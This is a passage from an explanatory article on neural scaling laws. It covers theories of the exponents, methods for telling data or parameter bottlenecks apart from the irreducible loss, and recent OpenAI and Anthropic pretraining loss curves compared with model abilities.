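In experiments where small "student" networks learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured d was consistently close to 4/α, as the theory predicts. When a teacher added together separate functions of different inputs, α depended on the function with the largest dimension, which the theory also predicts. Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, matched the theory too. Bahri and colleagues found the relationship less clear across a wider range of image datasets. But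 merging 100 picture categories into broader groups left their exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the pictures changed it strongly. This fits the idea that the exponent depends on the shape of the input data.

The theory fits language much less well. An exponent of 0.076 would imply a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The theory predicts only that α is at least 4/d, because a function with special structure can be easier to approximate. A d of 90 or more is compatible with this, but it lowers the bound to 0.044 or less, which is too loose to be very useful. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

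Subtracting the irreducible loss first, as the derivation requires, widens the mismatch. Exponents for the reducible loss of language models are about 0.35, which would imply a d of only about 11.

### Learning skills in order of use

Text might instead be a collection of separate skills and facts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these quanta and make three assumptions about them. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

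p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1),

where p_k is the share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. If a network must train on some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it, rare quanta need much larger datasets, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)) and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

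As an example, let α be 1, so that p_k is about 0.61/k². Suppose that each skill takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples.

| Parameters | Examples | Skills that fit in the model | Skills with enough examples | Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 24 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 10 million | 20 | 246 | 20 | 3.0% |
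| 200,000 | 10 million | 200 | 246 | 200 | 0.3% |

The reducible loss is proportional to the last column. Making the model ten times larger hardly helps, because the dataset has too few examples to learn the 25th skill or any rarer one. Using a hundred times more data doesn't help at all, because the model has no capacity left for more skills. Doing both cuts the reducible loss tenfold.

In this model, rare skills need more examples and also take longer to learn. Repeating the data for extra epochs gives the network more training steps, which help until it has learned every skill that has enough examples in the data. After that the loss levels off, much as it does under the effective-data law, and nothing in the model would make it rise again.

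Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with these properties. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates.

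The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia, a public family of language models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of 1.083. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose loss depended on the parameters in similar ways. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is as consistent with the 1.35 implied by fits that subtract the irreducible loss as it is with 1.083, so the test is too imprecise to support much.

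The predicted relation between the two exponents also fits poorly. It makes the data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent. The refitted Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fit gave 0.366. For the 2020 laws, the predicted data exponent is 0.071, but the measured one is 0.095.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. For most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes. They also note that in their model, parameters and data limit the number of quanta independently, whereas real networks can partly substitute one for the other. The grid of 404 runs that Videau and colleagues analysed shows such an interaction.

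A network might also learn both skills and smooth variation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* proposes a model of natural datasets based on percolation theory, which describes how randomly connected points form clusters. The model has two regimes, one with many separate subtasks and one with a single dominant manifold, and both lead to power laws.

### Linear models with exact solutions

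Mathematicians can calculate the loss exactly for some much simpler models. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. In a random-feature model, the features come from a network with random, untrained layers.

The data vary more in some directions of feature space than in others. Suppose that the variance in the i-th direction, counting from the largest, is

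λ_i = 1/i^(1+α).

The list of these variances is called the spectrum, and each direction the model hasn't learned adds to the loss in proportion to its variance. With unlimited data, a model with P features can learn roughly the first P directions. The remaining loss is the sum of λ_i over all later directions, which is proportional to 1/P^α. With unlimited features, D examples give D equations, which determine roughly D directions, so the loss is proportional to 1/D^α. Bahri and colleagues confirmed that the two exponents are equal in random-feature models of handwritten digits, where the spectrum followed a power law. The same models showed variance-limited scaling when one resource was plentiful.

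Training time also limits how far the loss falls. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance λ_i, so after time t it has learned the directions where λ_i is greater than about 1/t. There are about t^(1/(1+α)) of these, and the remaining loss is proportional to t^(-α/(1+α)).

If α = 1 and the model has 1,000 features and 5,000 examples, it learns about 100 directions in a time of 10,000, in suitable units, and time is the bottleneck. By a time of around 1 million, it has learned about 1,000 directions, as many as its features allow. The loss then levels off, and only more features can lower it further. Once there are about 5,000 features, data becomes the bottleneck. Each extra epoch adds to t but not to D. More epochs do no harm in this noise-free version, but if the examples contain random errors, long training can fit those errors and raise the loss on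 new data.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) derives a joint law for parameters and data in a random-feature model. Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed linear regression as the model and dataset grow together, and Bordelon and colleagues (2024) developed a similar model that describes the course of training.

The linear and quantisation models both have an ordered list and a cutoff set by the scarcest resource. But in the linear model, one example can help to determine many directions, while in the quantisation model each example teaches only one skill. The linear model's equal exponents are closer than the quantisation model's to the Chinchilla values of 0.348 and 0.366. Its main weakness is that its features are fixed, whereas language models learn their own. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*,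 argue that theories with fixed features therefore offer limited guidance for language models.

### Storing more words than there are dimensions

A language model of width 1,000 represents each token as a list of 1,000 numbers, which is a direction in 1,000 dimensions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular to each other, so the model represents tokens with overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

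In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect in a small artificial model that has to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then recover them. They varied how much superposition the model used. With little superposition, it stored roughly the m most common features and ignored the rest. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the quantisation model.

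With strong superposition, the model stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. Geometry limits how small the interference can be. For many vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between two of them is at least about 1/m. With 50,000 vectors, this minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. The loss was therefore inversely proportional to the model's width, m, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The loss fell faster than this only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

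Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of public models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91, and the exponent for the Chinchilla models was 0.88. Both exponents are close to 1, but wider models are usually deeper too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. The team expects this and suggests that losses from width and depth may fall at similar rates.

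Superposition can also help explain the exponent for parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as width³, so a loss proportional to 1/width falls as 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the measured 0.35. Of the explanations for the effect of model size, this one has the best support from real language models, but it doesn't cover dataset size or training steps.

### Does the data set the exponent?

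Liu and Gore combine superposition with two other mechanisms, and argue that the exponents are the same for any ordinary text:

L = E + a/τ^(1/3) + b/width + c/layers.

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates so far. The 1/layers term comes from averaging errors across layers, as described earlier. The exponent of 1/3 for training comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives this exponent for cases where one or a few tokens are much more likely than all the others. As the model's predictions sharpen, the gradient and the loss both shrink as power laws, whatever the details of the data.

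Liu and Gore let the exponent vary and found values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Their theory also implies an exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, for compute, which is within the range of 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla results. However, Porian and colleagues found a lower exponent, about 0.1, for their tuned models.

They also conclude that the number of steps, rather than the amount of distinct text, may limit pretraining, so developers could reuse data once they have enough variety. The experiments on repetition support this for a few epochs but not for many.

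Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the exponent for data from the statistics of the text. They argue that more text lets a model use tokens further back. The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as 1/n^β. In a dataset of D tokens, random sampling produces false correlations of about 1/√D. The model can learn to use a distant token only if the real correlation is stronger than that, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)).

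The benefit of looking further back depends on how much easier the next token becomes to predict. If the remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as 1/n^γ, then

L − E ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

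For TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

The team trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error for up to 10 of the 12 dataset sizes on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. In a more demanding test, the team measured the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens. They then rescaled these curves using β and γ, following the theory, and the curves nearly coincided.

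This is the most impressive prediction so far, because the team didn't adjust any constants to fit the scaling curves. They did have to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible long passages to measure it by counting. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while today's models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of over 100,000 tokens. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks.

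The predicted exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the data early on, when a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, but softmax would determine it later, once the predictions become sharp. The fitting method may also contribute to the difference, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ without subtracting an irreducible loss, which tends to make exponents smaller.

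*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from a chain of known regularities in language, starting with Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It does not explain why the entropy of text follows a power law. However, power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data, since Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) found it in networks trained on random walks, which have no explicit power-law structure.

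### What the theories leave out

None of these theories models a complete transformer as developers train it. The manifold argument treats a network as a set of linear pieces, and the quantisation model treats it as limited storage. The artificial model of superposition has no transformer layers. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a deep network can combine the tokens within its usable distance, but don't explain how attention does this. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theories apply to large language models, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats the origin of the exponents as an open question.

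The theories also constrain exponents much more than coefficients, which developers still have to measure. In Liu and Gore's framework, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the parameter coefficient. Overestimating that ratio by 10% would raise a recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter to about 27.

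## How can a bottleneck be told apart from a real floor?

Theories of scaling explain why a loss curve approaches a limit, but they don't give the limit's value. When a curve flattens, the cause may be a scarce resource, a poor training recipe or the irreducible loss, and all three look the same on a plot. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the resource or the recipe and see whether the loss starts falling again.

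Gains shrink along every power law, so it also helps to check that the curve has really flattened. The blog post *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power law predicts. A new run should therefore be compared with the forecast for its size, not with the gain from the previous run.

### Changing one thing at a time

The test has four steps:

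1. Keep the model, the text and the length of training fixed, and retune the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the weight decay. If the loss falls, the recipe was at least part of the problem.
2. Increase one resource by a large factor, retune, and train to the end of a complete schedule. Then go back to the starting point and do the same for each of the others.
3. Increase all the resources together, in case two of them are equally scarce and hide each other's effect.
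4. Compare each fall in loss with the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

Suppose three models each have a loss of about 2.24 nats. In the table, the losses of the first two come from the refitted Chinchilla equation. The third was trained on text that is harder to predict, with an irreducible loss of 2.20 nats, and its parameter and data terms are 0.02 each.

| Model | Fall from 4 times the parameters | Fall from 4 times the data | Fall from both | Diagnosis |
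|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 | Data bottleneck |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 | Parameter bottleneck |
| Harder text, both terms small | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 | Close to the floor |

The falls in the last row are so small that differences between random seeds could hide them. Confirming a floor therefore takes repeated runs or a much larger increase in resources.

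With a fixed amount of text, the loss can stop falling with extra compute while it is still above the irreducible loss. Bryant and Liu call this level the effective floor, and it falls towards the irreducible loss as the dataset grows. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using six datasets, ranging from 10 to 60,000 images, and the loss levelled off lower when there were more images. Someone who saw only the runs with 1,000 images could have mistaken their limit for the irreducible loss.

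Settings need retuning each time the scale changes because the best values change too. For example, the best weight decay rises steeply as a model grows on a fixed dataset. A researcher who enlarges the model but keeps the old settings may see no improvement and wrongly blame the data. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier recipes get worse with more compute on fixed data, while rescaled settings and ensembles keep the loss falling. Its rule for choosing settings stayed near-optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit it.

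Their law adds two terms to the Chinchilla equation, a penalty for overfitting and a benefit from ensembling. The benefit is proportional to

(1 − 1/M)^μ,

where M is the number of models in the ensemble and μ is a fitted exponent. This factor is 0 for a single model and approaches 1 for a very large ensemble. In this law, the limit for a single model is therefore higher than the limit for an ensemble trained on the same text.

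### The limit predicted in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own laws would have to fail, and suggested that the failure might reveal the entropy of language, meaning the part of text that no model can predict. Under the compute law, the loss of an efficient run falls as C^−0.050. Under the 2020 allocation, the text used by such a run grows slowly:

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens,

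with C in petaflop/s-days. The data law sets the lowest loss that this much text allows. Loss under that law falls as D^−0.095, so the limit falls only as C^−0.026. The compute law starts higher but falls about twice as fast, so the two lines have to cross.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens used | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss allowed by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
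| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The predictions in the last row contradict each other, because an efficient run would reach a loss of 1.33 nats on text for which the data law predicts a loss no lower than 1.49. The data law came from runs that could repeat their text until repetition stopped helping, so a single pass over the same text shouldn't reach a lower loss.

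With the paper's constants, the lines cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, with 1.2 trillion parameters and 250 billion tokens. The paper's own round figures are 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten. These figures are fragile, because using the main text's slightly different formula for the tokens, 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, moves the crossing to about 107,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.49 nats.

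Kaplan and colleagues thought the most obvious interpretation was that their laws break down at or before the crossing. They also made a more ambitious guess. The text needed to control overfitting grows much faster than the text an efficient run uses, so models might not be able to grow past a trillion parameters without a different kind of data requirement. If so, perhaps models of that size have already extracted all the reliable information in the text, and the loss at the crossing is a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

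They also imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage. This would raise every loss by the same amount, so the curves would flatten sooner, but the crossing would stay at the same compute. They concluded that the crossing might be meaningful even if the loss levelled off before reaching it.

The guess that the crossing marks a floor does not follow from the equations. Past the crossing, the data law still predicts that the loss will fall by 1.8% with each doubling of compute, compared with 3.4% before it. The position of the crossing also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and data, and that choice can't affect how predictable the text is.

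### What happened to the forecast

Training runs have since used far more compute than the predicted crossing point. Meta's Llama 3 had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026). That is about 440,000 petaflop/s-days, which is 44 times the predicted crossing and outside the tenfold margin of error.

This doesn't test the forecast directly, because developers had changed how they divided compute. Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, for which the 2020 formula recommends roughly 200 billion tokens, but it trained on 1.4 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training text grows as C^0.5 and the limit from the data law falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law. With the other 2020 constants unchanged, the lines cross only beyond 10³⁶ petaflop/s-days, so in practice the contradiction is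 gone. It can't arise within the Chinchilla equation, because that equation gives both the loss for a given amount of compute and the limit set by the data.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) correctly predicted that its way of dividing compute between model size and data would run short of text. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, used close to 11,000 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the amount of compute at which the paper predicted the shortage. For a model of this size trained on this much text, the refitted Chinchilla equation gives a loss of 1.99 nats, with the data term making up about three quarters of the reducible part. The equation gives 1.96 for the best division of the same compute. The difference is small, but a real floor would be the same however the compute was divided. The evidence therefore favours a data bottleneck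 created by the 2020 split over a limit set by language.

### Why the irreducible loss is hard to estimate

No training run reaches the irreducible loss, so researchers estimate it as a constant in a fitted equation, and the answer depends on the rest of the equation. The original Chinchilla fit put it at 1.69 nats. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The two equations still agree closely for models of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues trained:

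| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For a trillion parameters, the original fit predicts a loss below the refit's floor. The original fit also implies that a model with a loss of 1.95 nats could improve by another 0.26 nats, while the refit implies only 0.13.

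The original 1.69 is close to the 2020 forecast of 1.7 nats, but probably by coincidence. The two studies used different text and different vocabularies, of about 32,000 and 50,000 tokens, so their losses aren't on the same scale. The refitted value also doesn't match the forecast.

A simulation shows why the floor is so hard to find. Let the true loss follow the refitted equation at the best split of compute, which is approximately

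L = 1.82 + 0.736 × (10²⁰/C)^0.178,

with C now in operations. Suppose a team measures this loss without any noise at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations. It then fits one law with a floor fixed at 1.5 and another with no floor.

| Compute (operations) | True loss | Fitted law, floor of 1.5 | Fitted law, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.91 |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
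| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.82 | 1.50 | 0 |

Over the measured range, the law with the wrong floor, 1.5, is off by about 0.01 nats and the law with no floor by at most 0.03. Ordinary variation between runs could hide errors of this size. At ten times the largest measured budget, the law with the wrong floor is still within 0.04 nats, but the law with no floor is 0.11 nats too low. The loss predicted with no floor falls below the true floor at about 9 × 10²² operations.

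The fitted exponents compensate for the wrong floors. The true exponent is 0.178, but the fit gives 0.124 with a floor of 1.5 and 0.052 with no floor, close to the 0.050 of the 2020 compute law. A slow decline towards a low floor can look the same as a faster decline towards a high one over a wide range. The diagnostic test has the same weakness, because the floor it implies depends on the assumed exponents. In the first row of its table, quadrupling both resources lowers the loss by 0.17 nats. With exponents of about 0.35, that is 39% of the reducible loss, so about 0.43 nats were reducible. With exponents of 0.1, it would be only 13%, so 1.3 nats would have been reducible and the floor would be below 1 nat.

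The published laws behave much like the simulated ones. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adjusts the 2020 law to plot it alongside the original Chinchilla fit. The two curves stay within 0.05 nats of each other from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, but at 10²⁶ they give 1.32 and 1.80 nats. Weng also includes a toy simulation in her discussion of how hard scaling laws are to fit in practice.

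Even a precise estimate of the constant wouldn't be the entropy of language in general. The 2020 losses are averages over passages of 1,024 tokens, and the first tokens of a passage are hard to predict because little text comes before them. A model that can read more of the preceding text may get below a floor estimated with short passages. A floor can also come from the kind of network rather than the text.

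### When the slope changes

A curve can also bend and then continue along a new power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves with a formula that allows any number of bends, or breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

Here y is the error or loss, x is the resource, and a is the limit. y − a falls with exponent c₀ when x is well below d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when x is well above it. The curve becomes shallower if c₁ is negative and steeper if it is positive, and f determines how gradual the change is. The 2020 forecast, read literally, is a case of this formula with a = 0, a break at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and an exponent that drops from 0.050 to about 0.026.

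With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Testing whether the formula predicts larger runs is more useful. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on a public benchmark. It gave the best predictions for 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula did so for 14% and 10%. However, a version with two breaks was among the alternatives that Bryant and Liu's law usually outperformed.

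Breaks in a scaling curve make a floor hard to identify, because a slow stretch can come before a faster one. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and averaged over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall more steeply at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve accurately only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

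Language-model loss averages over many skills, which should smooth out most such jumps. Still, a plateau in one measure of performance is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit, particularly when that measure covers a single narrow task.

### How the method of fitting affects the answer

Researchers who agree on the data can still get different answers. *(Mis)Fitting* finds that the choice of equation, the training setup and how the fit is optimised can each change the fitted law, and with it a study's conclusions. For example, the floor of 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit came from a fitting program that stopped too early.

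One Chinchilla method fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with the same compute. Czech and colleagues found that it gives systematically wrong estimates of the best split of compute between parameters and training data, even on simulated measurements with no noise. A parabola is symmetrical, but the loss often rises faster on one side of the best model size than on the other. On the published Llama 3 measurements, the method gave too few parameters. Czech and colleagues estimated that this would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million (90% range $412,000 to $2.9 million).

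That error is modest for a run of this size, but a wrong floor can do more harm over a long extrapolation. For example, Vegesna and colleagues extend their law to 5 trillion distinct tokens and 10²⁹ operations, where the recommended parameter count is about 7,000 times that of the Chinchilla rule. Their law may be correct, but a small error in any of its exponents could change that ratio greatly.

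Most studies also report a single best-fitting curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolating from such a curve as inherently uncertain and takes a Bayesian approach instead. A range of plausible curves would at least show when the data are consistent with both a floor of 1.5 and one of 1.8.

### What a study should report

*(Mis)Fitting* proposes a checklist for scaling studies in general. To attribute a plateau to one resource, a study needs to report at least:

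- the held-out text, the vocabulary and the length of the passages;
- the number of parameters, distinct tokens, tokens processed and training steps for each run, and whether the parameter count includes embeddings;
- the learning-rate schedule, the other settings, and how the team retuned them at each scale;
- the change in loss from increasing each resource alone and all of them together, alongside the variation between random seeds;
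- the fitted equation, any runs left out, the uncertainty in the floor, and the results of fitting other plausible equations;
- how well the fitted law predicts larger runs that the team left out of the fit.

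## What do scaling laws say about the limits on today's largest models?

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the loss of GPT-4, its largest model at the time, before training had finished. As the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the team trained much smaller models by the same method, with thousands of times less compute, and fitted

L = a/C^b + c

to their losses on OpenAI's own code, where c is the irreducible loss. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss came out very close. Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a later discussion among OpenAI researchers, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase their best held-out text.

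A forecast like this assumes that nothing changes except scale. The large run has to use the same kind of text and the same design as the small ones, with settings that suit its size. There has to be enough fresh text for the whole run, or data becomes a bottleneck that the small runs didn't have. The curve also has to continue without a break, and the estimate of the floor, c, has to be good, because an error in it matters more the further the curve extends. An outsider forecasting next year's models doesn't know the recipe or budget, as OpenAI did for its own model.

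Abilities were harder to predict than loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which are trained only to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 nats (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, 0.91 (2.5) for GPT-4 and 0.76 (2.1) for a model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. These losses aren't comparable with the roughly 2 nats that large models reach on web text, because code is more predictable than prose.

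Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the models' losses against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year of releases, so its slope is much less certain than the first line's.

Loss barely fell during the slow period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and continued to fall through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model.

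Under a fixed scaling law with steady growth in compute, loss falls by less each year. If it falls by more each year instead, compute must have started growing faster, the training text or method must have improved, or the measurement must have changed.

### What changed in early 2026?

One possible explanation is a change in how the loss was measured. OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 used one vocabulary, and models from GPT-4o onwards used a larger one. A larger vocabulary generally splits the same code into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart hides some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the vocabulary changed in 2024, so this can't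 explain a sharp fall in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. The text is also all code, so a developer who adds more or better code to the training mixture will lower this loss more than the loss on other text. OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent chart for prose.

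gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation and argues that METR should have included it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Having fixed its problems, the company could apply all that research at once and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated this model from the base of GPT-6.2, and that the largest runs take three or four, so there was time for another increase in scale. gw offers this as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

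Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports this account with a forecast, made before the change, that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. It calculated that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the very largest runs had grown fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period. With the compute exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla equation, tripling compute removes 18% of the reducible loss and multiplying it by 56 removes 51%. A nearly flat curve is roughly what a scaling law predicts for developers who hardly increase pretraining compute.

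GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of about 0.876, was the exception during the flat period and is harder to fit into this explanation. *GPT 4.5* quotes researchers who describe each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in scale, which would make GPT-4.5 a tenfold step beyond GPT-4. But with an exponent of 0.178, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 corresponds to only 1.6 times the compute if the floor is 0.5 nats, and 2.7 times if it is 0.7. The exponent may be smaller for code, the change of vocabulary may hide part of the gain, or the training run may have used its compute poorly.

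In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which resource was the bottleneck. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as GPT-4, extra compute would be enough to explain their losses, but if they fell below it, better text or better methods must have helped. The published losses alone are consistent with almost any answer, because the floor on the loss is unknown. The following table uses the same exponent to convert the drop in loss from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 into an equivalent increase in compute.

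| Assumed floor | Reducible loss of GPT-4 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 1,100 times |

Fivefold annual growth for three and a half years gives a 280-fold increase. That would be more than enough if either of the first two floors is correct, but too little if the third is, in which case large gains in efficiency would also be needed. OpenAI expects to reach losses between 0.68 and 0.7, so it presumably believes the floor is below that range.

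### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, presented it as a reply to Pachocki. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Loss falls over time in both companies' charts, but each company uses its own code and units, so only the shapes are comparable.

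Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's ability after pretraining. Loss predicts the finished product's ability much less well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures Anthropic used to show this. They measure ability by score on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
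|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two predict code almost equally well, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which predicts code better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

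In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The scaling laws for loss don't cover this stage. They relate parameters, text and training steps to how well a model predicts existing text, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so the amount of text on the web doesn't limit it directly, but a shortage of other things does, such as tasks with answers that a program can check.

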